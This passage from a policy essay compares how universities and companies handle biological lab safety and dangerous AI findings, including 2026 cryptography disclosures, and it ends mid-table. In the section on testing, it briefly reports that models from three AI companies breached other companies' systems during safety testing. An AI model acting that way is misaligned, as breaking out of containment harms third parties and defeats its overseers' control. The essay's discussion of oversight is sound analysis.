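Balbontin and colleagues did not give rates by sector. In a later study by agency staff, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) calculated the rates in the second column below. The numbers of people come from another later study by agency staff, *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026).

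| Sector | Exposure incidents per 1,000 licences (yearly average, 2016–2023) | People exposed, 2016–2024 | Confirmed or suspected infections, 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government public health | 165.3 | 124 | 4 |
| Government animal health | 123.7 | 24 | 3 |
| Academic | 106.9 | 193 | 13 |
| Hospital | 106.5 | 596 | 11 |
| Private industry | 11.5 | 100 | 4 |

Government laboratories have the highest rates. The agency's staff found no study showing that public health laboratories work less safely, and they suggested that the small number of licences may distort the figures. Animals that bite and scratch may explain some of the veterinary rate. A single incident can also dominate a year's figures. In 2022, 47 of the 93 people exposed inhaled the same bacterium in one incident (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada,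 2022*).

Academic and hospital laboratories have almost the same exposure rate, and companies have a far lower one. In Canada in 2023, companies held 533 licences and had four confirmed exposures, while academic institutions held 216 licences and had 32 (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*).

### What a licence measures

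The weakness of these rates is that the agency calculates them per licence, not per hour worked or per staff member, because it does not collect the size of each workforce. Guidance from the Public Health Agency of Canada (2026) describes a licence holder, a biological safety officer and the individuals who work under the licence's authority. There may be few or many of these individuals.

From 2016 to 2023, the academic rate per licence was 9.3 times the industrial rate. If the average academic licence covered 9.3 times as much laboratory work as the average company licence, the two sectors would have the same rate per hour of work.

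The American select agent figures allow a rough check on whether a ninefold difference is plausible. They work out at about 42 approvals per academic institution and 31 per company, a ratio of about 1.4. But they include only people cleared to handle a short list of dangerous agents. A Canadian licence also covers common bacteria such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, which many more students and researchers may handle on a large campus. The Canadian ratio could therefore be well above the American one, though a ratio of nine would be surprising.

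The sectors also do different kinds of work. Company laboratories tend to repeat standardized tests, as Tran and colleagues noted in 2026, whereas people exposed in academic laboratories were about as likely to be doing research on live animals as ordinary microbiology. An academic laboratory could therefore have more accidents per hour without being more careless than a company would be with the same experiments. This seriously limits how much accident rates can help someone decide where to put a dangerous project, because the project would bring its own hazards.

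Still, some details fit the worries about academic training. Students made up 45% of the people exposed in academic laboratories, and needles or other sharp objects were the most common route. Problems with protective equipment affected at least a quarter of the people exposed in academic and veterinary laboratories, but fewer than a tenth in companies and public health laboratories. These percentages cover only people who were exposed, so they can't show that students are at greater risk. If students did half the laboratory work at the same risk as everyone else, they would make up about half of the people exposed.

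In 2024, company accidents exposed four people each on average, the most of any sector. Over the nine years, companies also had the largest share of exposed people in incidents rated moderately severe. Laboratories choose their own sector when they register and can pick only one, so a teaching hospital may be in either the academic or the hospital row.

### When honesty looks like danger

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that people will. Nafees and colleagues mention that an inspection in Canada found unreported exposures dating back as far as 2016. Manheim and Lewis explain that people are tempted not to report accidents because the worker who does may be blamed and the laboratory may lose funding.

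To see how much this can distort a comparison, suppose there are 1,000 university laboratories and 1,000 company laboratories, all the same size and doing the same work.

| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that happen | 40 | 60 |
| Share that staff report | 75% | 20% |
| Accidents in the official figures | 30 | 12 |

Universities have a third fewer accidents than companies, but in the official figures they look two and a half times as dangerous. A politician who relied on those figures might move the research to companies and cause more accidents. Universities would also learn that they had lost the work because they reported accidents honestly.

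The same reasoning applies to Canada. The reported gap between universities and companies is the product of three ratios:

$$\text{reported gap} = \text{risk ratio} \times \text{size ratio} \times \text{reporting ratio}$$

The ratios compare universities with companies on real accidents per hour of work (risk), hours of work per licence (size), and the share of accidents that staff report (reporting). If the size and reporting ratios were both 3, which is not extreme, together they would account for a ninefold gap, leaving almost no difference in real risk. The Canadian figures can't rule this out without better data.

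Infection counts partly test whether companies report fewer exposures than universities merely because they ignore minor ones, since an illness is harder to overlook than a splash. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) found in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* that five of the nine confirmed infections in that period came from exposures nobody had noticed at the time. The gap between companies and universities hardly shrinks when only infections are counted. From 2016 to 2024, academic laboratories had 13 confirmed or suspected infections and companies had four. If the 2023 licence numbers were typical, academic laboratories had about eight times as many infections per licence.

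This makes careless reporting of small accidents by companies a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out, since there were only four infections and a company could fail to report an infection too. It also doesn't account for differences in licence size. On balance, the Canadian data favor companies for everyday laboratory safety, but probably by much less than nine to one.

Public scrutiny can expose accidents at universities more than at companies, as a case at Texas A&M University shows. In 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis, a disease that people usually get from animals, while cleaning equipment in a select agent laboratory. The university did not report the infection to CDC until the following year, when the Sunshine Project was pursuing its records. Other workers had signs of exposure to Q fever, another animal disease. CDC suspended the university's select agent research,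 and the university later paid a $1 million fine. Outsiders found out partly because Texas A&M was a public university whose records they could request, so the scarcity of such stories about companies is weak evidence that companies have fewer accidents.

### The largest outbreaks

Everyday exposures mostly threaten the people in the room. Accidents that hurt many outsiders are rarer and are distributed quite differently. The table below lists some of the best known, drawn largely from Dhawan and colleagues, Manheim and Lewis, and Garbuglia and colleagues.

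| Event | Who ran the site | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Live virus in Cutter's polio vaccine, United States, 1955 | Company | 164 people severely paralyzed, 10 deaths |
| Smallpox, Birmingham, England, 1978 | University | One death |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Military | At least 66 deaths |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Government institute | Two researchers infected, 6 to 11 others, one death |
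| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright, England, 2007 | Public institute and company | Outbreak in livestock |
| Poliovirus, Belgium, 2014 | Company | No known illness |
| *Brucella*, Lanzhou, China, 2019 | State-owned company | 10,528 cases by November 2020 |

Most of the leaks that harmed many people came from factories making vaccines or weapons, not from university experiments. The likely reason is that a plant growing bacteria by the tank can release enough to infect a town, while a professor usually works with small samples. At Sverdlovsk, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and ran the machines for several hours without replacing it. In Lanzhou, a vaccine plant used expired disinfectant, and bacteria drifted out in the air.

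Even these cases are hard to classify. Garbuglia and colleagues place the Lanzhou outbreak at a veterinary research institute, where the first infections were found, but Chinese officials traced it to the vaccine plant next door. The plant belonged to a state-owned company, so it could count as either industry or government. Some people would not call the Cutter case an escape, because the vaccine was a faulty product.

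The Pirbright leak is even harder to attribute to one sector. A public research institute and a vaccine company, Merial, shared the site and the drains that carried their waste, and both worked with the strain that infected the cattle. Investigators blamed leaking pipes but could not establish for certain whose virus it was.

The source is even less certain for two of the largest outbreaks that may have started in a laboratory. In 1977, an H1N1 flu strain nearly identical to one from around 1950 spread around the world. Dhawan and colleagues think it probably escaped during vaccine research in China or the Soviet Union, but nobody has identified the institution. They also describe a 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease mosquitoes spread among horses and people, which caused at least 100,000 human cases and about 300 deaths. Many investigators suspect an escape because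 the virus matched a strain that a local laboratory used in diagnostic tests.

The origin of COVID-19 is also in dispute. Some scientists and officials think the virus spread naturally from animals to people, while others suspect an accident connected with research in Wuhan. The pandemic killed millions of people and would outweigh all other entries combined in a count of deaths from laboratory accidents, so a ranking of sectors by deaths depends on whether it is included. Including it would also require deciding whether a state research institute belongs with universities or with government.

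The quantity released also matters less for the research this comparison is mainly about. Anthrax and *Brucella* rarely pass from one person to another, so the number of victims depends largely on how much gets out. A flu virus that spreads easily can start an outbreak from one infected worker. In Beijing, two infected researchers started a small chain of SARS cases, and one researcher's mother died. An experiment that made a pathogen more transmissible could be just as dangerous in a small university laboratory as in a factory, so the factories' bad record is weak evidence that universities are safer places for such experiments.

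Governments have also concealed accidents. The Soviet authorities blamed the anthrax deaths on contaminated meat, and the secret police reportedly destroyed hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted what had happened only in 1992. Companies have kept quiet too. After the Cutter disaster, a report on 37 polio cases linked to another manufacturer, Wyeth, stayed confidential.

### Thefts, losses and insiders

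There is even less evidence on theft and deliberate misuse, the $T$ of the earlier formula. The Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft in 2024. Canada received one report between 2018 and 2022, after a student threatened to steal a biological agent, but the Canadian agency concluded that no theft had occurred. These cases are too few to show which sector guards its pathogens better.

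Losses are more common but mostly less alarming than they sound. American laboratories reported nine in 2024. In one case the institution later recovered the material, and the other eight resulted from poor record-keeping, such as staff using up or destroying samples without updating the inventory. Two other reports concerned agents found outside registered space or missing from an institution's records. Without a good inventory, a laboratory can't notice when something disappears, as the forgotten smallpox vials found on NIH's campus in 2014 showed.

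Every sector has had trouble keeping track of its materials. Manheim and Lewis list missing anthrax specimens at Texas A&M in 2003 and missing mice from a plague experiment at a New Jersey medical university in 2004. In 2004 and 2005, thousands of laboratories around the world received test kits from a commercial supplier that contained H2N2, the type of flu virus behind the 1957 pandemic. No infections followed, but the mistake put the virus into ordinary delivery networks when many younger people had no immunity to it.

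The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies to handle select agents, whoever employs them, and approval lasts three years. In 2024 it identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, most often because they were in the country unlawfully or had a serious criminal conviction. For pathogens that are not select agents, vetting depends much more on the employer. Companies may find it easier to run background checks on their staff than universities do on students and visiting researchers.

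The select agent figures give no sign that academic select agent laboratories have unusually high staff turnover, which would be a security concern. Approvals last three years, so about a third should come up for renewal in a typical year, and anything above that suggests new staff. Approvals granted in 2024 equaled 45% of the year-end total at academic institutions and 53% at companies. One year's figures could be misleading, though, and an expanding company would need more approvals even without high turnover.

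The best-known insider case suggests that records checks have limits. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland. He died in 2008 before facing trial, and some scientists still doubt that he did it. If the FBI was right, the worst biological attack in recent American history came from a trusted expert at a secure government site. Guards and locks are designed mainly to keep outsiders out, so stopping an insider may depend more on colleagues who notice troubling behavior and managers who act on it than on whether the laboratory is academic or commercial.

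At the other extreme, some laboratories operate without any authority knowing about them. In December 2022, a city code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. The building housed an unlicensed private laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labeled with the names of pathogens. Federal authorities later arrested its operator on charges over the sale of COVID-19 test kits. The CDC said it had found no evidence of select agents, but a congressional committee criticized the agency for not testing the samples.

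Reedley is poor evidence about normal companies, most of which have employees, landlords and insurers who would object to such a laboratory. But it does show that accident figures for industry can't include laboratories nobody knows about. The Reedley operator had a rented warehouse, no public funding and no biosafety committee to answer to, and a local official found the laboratory only because of a hose. An illegal laboratory at a university would have to escape the notice of safety staff and colleagues in the same building, which is difficult but not impossible.

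## How do universities and AI companies handle dangerous findings?

The dangerous products of AI research are mostly information, such as a proof, a method or a set of model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can run the model. $T$ and $P$ in the earlier formula therefore matter more here than in a pathogen laboratory, and the main safety decision is who gets to see the result.

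Someone who finds a dangerous capability in an AI system, or with its help, has roughly five choices.

| Choice | Who gains the ability | Can the finder take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the finding | Anyone who can follow it | No |
| Release the model weights | Anyone with suitable computers | No |
| Limit access | Approved users or paying customers | Usually, unless somebody leaks or steals it |
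| Tell those affected first | People who can repair the damage | Partly, since they can't forget it |
| Withhold | A few staff | Yes, unless somebody leaks or steals it |

Limits on access can fail quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online.

In software security, someone who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maker, who typically gets about three months to fix it before the finder publishes. Microsoft scientists did something similar after they found a gap in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They warned the suppliers and helped them improve the software before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. A nonprofit organization now decides who may see the sensitive details. NSABB had wanted this kind of selective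 access for the H5N1 papers.

### GPT-2 and what came after

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to hold back an AI model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, researchers at several universities studied how the model could be misused, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

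Some academics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and said they couldn't check its results without the model. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own full-size version of the model. They reasoned that if they could build it, so could many other people, and that researchers working on defenses should have it too. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to copy the model and planned to release the result, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. People in similar academic positions therefore made opposite decisions, and one release was enough to end OpenAI's restriction in practice.

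It is also unclear which sector deserves credit for OpenAI's caution. OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it announced GPT-2, and it set up its for-profit arm the next month.

OpenAI's later releases were more restrictive. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through its own servers and did not release the weights. It explained that selling access would pay for research, that few users could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused it. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it also did not disclose the model's size or how it was trained, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety.

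Leading American companies now commonly sell access to their models while keeping the weights private. Anthropic went further in April 2026 by opening Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released the weights of strong models. OpenAI did the same with two models in August 2025, after testing how dangerous a determined bad actor could make them.

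### AI models for biology

Universities and nonprofit institutes have built some of the most capable AI models for biology, so they can be compared more directly with companies in this field. Of the four models below, two came mainly from universities or nonprofits and two from companies. RFdiffusion and ESM3 can design proteins, AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, and Evo 2 works with DNA from all kinds of organisms.

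| Model | Builder | Initial release | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, 2023 | University of Washington and academic partners | Code and weights, for anyone | None in the model; its makers rely on screening of DNA orders |
| Evo 2, 2025 | Arc Institute, a nonprofit, with universities and the chip company Nvidia | Code, weights and training data, for anyone | Left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data |
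| ESM3, 2024 | EvolutionaryScale, a company | Weights of the smallest version; larger ones through its servers | Removed viruses and listed toxins from the small version's training data |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs | A website with limits on use | Consulted outside experts and controlled access |

The academic and nonprofit teams released everything, while the companies withheld their best versions, at least at first. Evo 2's makers were still cautious, but they limited what the model learned rather than who could use it. As a result, the model learned little about human viruses, which also makes it less useful to people developing vaccines against them.

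David Baker, who leads the University of Washington's protein design institute, and the Harvard geneticist George Church have argued that DNA synthesis is the best place for a safety check. A protein design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the molecule, and most people have to order the DNA for it. In 2024, Baker and more than 100 other scientists promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Open models let poorer laboratories take part in the research and let outsiders find mistakes. But the argument relies on screening that American law still does not require for privately funded buyers.

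Critics doubt that voluntary precautions are enough. Jassi Pannu, Tom Inglesby and others argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should require safety tests of the most capable biological models before release. Leaving out data is also a weak safeguard once the weights are public, because the developer can't control how others train the model further. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and add protections later.

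AlphaFold 3 drew the opposite complaint. *Nature* published the paper about it in May 2024 without the code, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that nobody could properly check or build on the work. DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts, but it acknowledged that it was protecting Isomorphic's drug discovery business. In November it released the code and offered the weights to academics who applied. MIT researchers released a comparable model, Boltz-1, to everyone that month.

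American policy leaves nearly all of these decisions to developers. In July 2026 the U.S. government stated that its ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research does not prohibit purely computational work, even work that designs "novel forms of biological agents," unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The funding policy applies when a scientist proposes to make or modify an agent based on such a design and the experiment would meet one of the policy's definitions.

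There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there, since a design file can't infect a technician and a broad ban on biological software would restrict much harmless medical research. The administration also wants more AI in science. According to Nextgov, biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission, a program begun in November 2025 to speed up research with AI.

The exemption is weak because one person can design something and another can make it. A university could publish a model or a design, and a company with no public money could then do the experiment, without either breaking the policy. The White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor AI in the life sciences. Monitoring could help the government notice a dangerous model, but the policy does not give the group power to approve one or delay its release, so outside review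 may come too late, as with the H5N1 papers.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps passwords, payments and messages secret. Cryptographers have traditionally published the attacks they find, because people trust a system only after many experts have tried and failed to break it.

Anthropic at first followed that tradition. In July it published two results from Claude Mythos, which Matthew Green discussed in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026). On 30 November it published more research, on mathematics behind the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. According to Christopher Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), outside cryptographers found this work interesting but no threat to systems in use.

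Anthropic and OpenAI handled another set of findings very differently, by privately telling the government, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use." The three offices, in consultation with the companies, had assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat."

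The NSA sounded more worried in a separate notice the same day. It called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat" to sensitive information (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*) and told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Both messages can be right. Adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a weakness that nobody can use yet may still expose the data they collect now.

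#### The joint statement and the reported pause

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

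OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention a pause in their research. Two days earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that the NSA asked both companies to halt it and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request by 4 December.

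Jim VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the talks had begun in the summer and also involved Google, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. The next day, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* cited two unnamed people who said all three had stopped. One of them said Anthropic had paused in October. Anthropic published papers in November that it could have finished before the pause, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

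If the reports are accurate, the companies gave up research in their own field at the request of an agency that was not funding it. Under the 2014 pause on pathogen research, the government could only encourage privately funded scientists to stop. The AI companies may have agreed because they thought the NSA was right, or because they did not want to antagonize a government that can make their business difficult. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government should make decisions about such work, including "who sees what when."

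#### Should the research slow down?

Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts secrecy when a discovery threatens systems in use. She is an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for her work on cryptography. She thinks researchers should disclose such discoveries carefully, because defenders need time to understand them and respond, but she thinks slowing discovery itself is a mistake. She argues that open research and repeated attacks by other experts made modern cryptography strong, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. If Americans stop looking, an adversary may find the same weakness first.

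The two companies cited Goldwasser's argument in their statement. They have an obvious interest in continuing their research, and she co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, but neither fact makes her wrong. The two companies made such discoveries separately, which supports her point that others could too.

Theft is a harder problem for her argument. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to advance its own. Each new result gives a thief more to take, so a pause lowers $T$ as well as $N$, the number of dangerous projects. Whether a pause reduces the total risk depends on how close rivals are to making the discoveries themselves, which the public cannot judge. A temporary pause to improve security is easier to justify than a long one, because defenders also lose what the research would have taught them.

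Ordinary disclosure is also difficult here because the weaknesses are in the mathematics. No single maker can issue a fix, so everyone who uses the affected systems has to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Many smaller organizations will probably take longer, and publishing everything before they finish would help attackers more than defenders.

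#### Who decided, and who could check?

The companies chose to look for weaknesses, report them and keep the methods secret. The government then helped decide what the public would learn. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said the company had been briefed, and British officials confirmed that an undisclosed finding existed. But Soghoian understood that those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, and noted that academic cryptographers had said very little. For *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Isabella Paoletto interviewed one academic cryptographer, Edoardo Persichetti of Florida Atlantic University, who was "fairly surprised" by the NSA's warning.

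NSA is well qualified to check the findings, and VandeHei considered it the only federal agency capable of doing so. It is less suited to decide alone what to disclose, because a spy agency can use weaknesses in other people's encryption. Soghoian asked whether NSA had already known about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it had, and only people with access to classified information could say. NIH had a milder version of this conflict over the H5N1 papers, but NSABB published its reasons and its vote.

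Outsiders still don't know which standards the findings affect, or whether the findings weaken the mathematical assumptions behind those standards or defeat them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Johnson blamed the lack of detail for a week of increasingly dire speculation. Employees' vague social media posts had been among the early clues, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the official announcement. Soghoian worried that frightened organizations would replace their encryption too hastily and cause new failures.

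A partial warning was probably still better than silence, because people who don't know about a danger have no reason to hurry. The government could reduce the confusion without revealing a method, for example by letting independent cryptographers examine the findings and publish a joint opinion on how urgent the problem is.

According to Reuters's sources, the NSA is instead considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or how widely they would apply. It said a clearance requirement could be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many encryption programs. If the rules also applied to universities, they could exclude much of the field, because clearances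 generally go only to US citizens and many graduate students are foreign.

### Do companies withhold more, and why?

In these cases, companies withheld more than universities. They kept the weights of many of their strongest models private, and the two that found the undisclosed weaknesses haven't published their methods. The university and nonprofit teams mostly released their models in full and took their precautions before release. But the sample is small, and the two sectors had different things to release. Universities rarely train the most capable general models, so they have had fewer chances to withhold one, and no university is known to have had to decide how to handle a comparable discovery in cryptography.

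A company that keeps a model on its own servers can block misuse and charge for every use, so safety and profit are hard to separate as motives. OpenAI acknowledged both benefits with GPT-3, and DeepMind had both reasons for restricting AlphaFold 3.

The motives are easier to tell apart when they conflict. A company that withholds a mathematical breakthrough gives up publicity and scientific credit and gains nothing obvious to sell. The cryptography findings are therefore better evidence of restraint for safety's sake, although pressure from the NSA may explain part of it. Withholding a model's size or training method, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, protects a lead over competitors whether or not it makes anyone safer. Companies that release their models' weights may also have commercial reasons, such as attracting developers to their products, so openness doesn't prove public spirit either.

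Withholding also protects the public only until someone else releases the same thing. The Brown graduates released their copy of GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI restricted the original, and an open rival to AlphaFold 3 appeared about six months after AlphaFold 3 did. Few academic groups could now afford to copy the largest language models that quickly, but another company could.

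## Would frontier AI research be safer in universities?

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at any time, now come almost entirely from companies. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, companies built 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025. Universities built one alone and five with companies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation, so the list isn't a complete count. It also includes models that were never at the frontier, and the academic share of frontier models is probably even smaller.

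Putting frontier research in universities would therefore mean moving it there, and somebody would have to pay for the move.

### Computing power, money and staff

Computing power is the main obstacle to doing frontier AI research in universities. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Big technology companies' data centers account for most of the growth.

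Quartz, citing the same index, puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, about 2.4 times what US universities spent on research across all fields in fiscal year 2024. Much of the private money goes into products and buildings, but universities could not raise even a fraction of it. The call for Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* set a budget of $75,000 per project.

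Universities seem to be shorter of money than of people. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia, according to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report. But few of those graduates will have run a training project on tens of thousands of chips, because hardly anyone outside the companies gets the chance.

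Smaller organizations can still build capable models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built a model that did about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It did this partly by choosing its training data carefully. This is encouraging for academic research but less so for safety, because it suggests that many laboratories with far fewer safeguards will later be able to build models with abilities now found only at the frontier.

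### Building a model and testing it

Testing a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so universities can do it well if they have access. Researchers can send tasks to a model on the company's servers, or download the model if the company has released the weights. The most common arrangement in 2025 was access through an interface to the developer's own servers, which developers offered for 45 of the 95 notable models. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95.

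Testing a model through a company's servers can show that it has a dangerous ability, but is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since the tester may not have found the right way to ask. To be surer, researchers need access to the model's internal workings or to a version without safety training, and usually only the developer can provide either. Developers also decide which tests to allow. In 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies not to suspend or sue people who look for flaws in good faith.

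Testing can itself cause accidents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Meta became the third major AI company, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. If three rich companies had trouble containing their own models, a computer science department shouldn't try the same tests on its ordinary network.

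The federal government now tests AI models too. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order the next month gave it up to 30 days with certain models before their developers share them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had wanted 14. As of August the government had not published its testing rules, and smaller AI companies complained that this gave an advantage to the large ones that had seen them. Academic testers could at least publish their methods, so that smaller companies could see them too.

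### Who reviews AI research on a campus?

Usually nobody reviews university AI research for danger to the public. The biosafety committees described earlier cover biological hazards. Universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), ethics committees that protect people who take part in research, but a professor who trains a model to find software flaws may have no participants.

Even when an IRB reviews an AI project, federal rules limit what it may consider. *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, published by PRIM&R, an association of research ethics professionals, quotes the instruction that boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained." A board can therefore ask whether volunteers consented to an experiment, but not whether criminals might use the resulting model. IRBs also have no authority over how others use published findings, according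 to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026). A compliance specialist told the trade newsletter Report on Research Compliance in 2024 that boards treated most AI research like any other research and might class it as minimal risk or exempt. She added that researchers often didn't give boards full information, partly because of commercial secrets.

In 2020 Stanford created an Ethics in Society Review, modeled on the IRB, for fields such as AI, which The Stanford Daily reported were "largely left out" of IRB reviews. Margaret Levi and her colleagues proposed the process because of the legal limits on IRBs, according to Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*. Applicants describe how their project might harm society and what they will do about it, and a panel responds before they receive funding. The $75,000 seed grants require a one-page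 statement of this kind. In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, and dual use was among the concerns it raised most often.

The Stanford review happens early enough to change a project, unlike any review the H5N1 papers received. But it applies only to particular grants, so a professor with company money could avoid it.

Conferences offer a later check. NeurIPS, one of the largest in AI, asks authors whether they obtained ethics approval for research on people. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) involved no human experiments, so "not applicable" would be a proper answer. NeurIPS also asks about safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse, but by then the model already exists. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommended that authors without a formal ethics process ask someone outside the project to question them. That would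 help, but unlike an ethics committee, that person couldn't refuse permission for the research.

In biology, the best argument for universities was that people with little to gain from an experiment review it before it starts. Most universities don't have such reviewers for AI, and a grant panel can't replace them when a student can do the work on an existing model for a few thousand dollars.

### What AI companies have promised

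The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests they will run and the precautions they will take if a model proves dangerous. Anthropic loosely modeled its safety levels on the biosafety level (BSL) system for laboratories. As with BSL, the organization doing the work chooses the level, but an AI company also writes the levels and can change them. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

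On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. In early December the White House and the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

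| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The companies have agreed when to hire an auditor but not when the audit must finish. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers have not signed the accord. The administration has said it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles's (2026) coverage of the vice president's remarks in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that officials were considering giving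 the accord legal force.

Auditors whom a company chooses and pays could lose the client over a harsh report, as could the firms that run biosafety committees for hire. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* criticized AI safety claims for still relying entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies had selected. It proposed a separate body to accredit and fund the assessors. Safety test results are also hard to compare. AI News highlighted the Stanford index's finding that companies rarely report them on a common set of benchmarks.

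Even weak oversight is better than none. A company that keeps its promises will have a safety team, an auditor and a board committee by February. Few universities have any of these for AI, mainly because they haven't yet had a model that needed them.

### Three bills in Congress

As of 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found a similar structure in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. Stronger state laws would stay in force.

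| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
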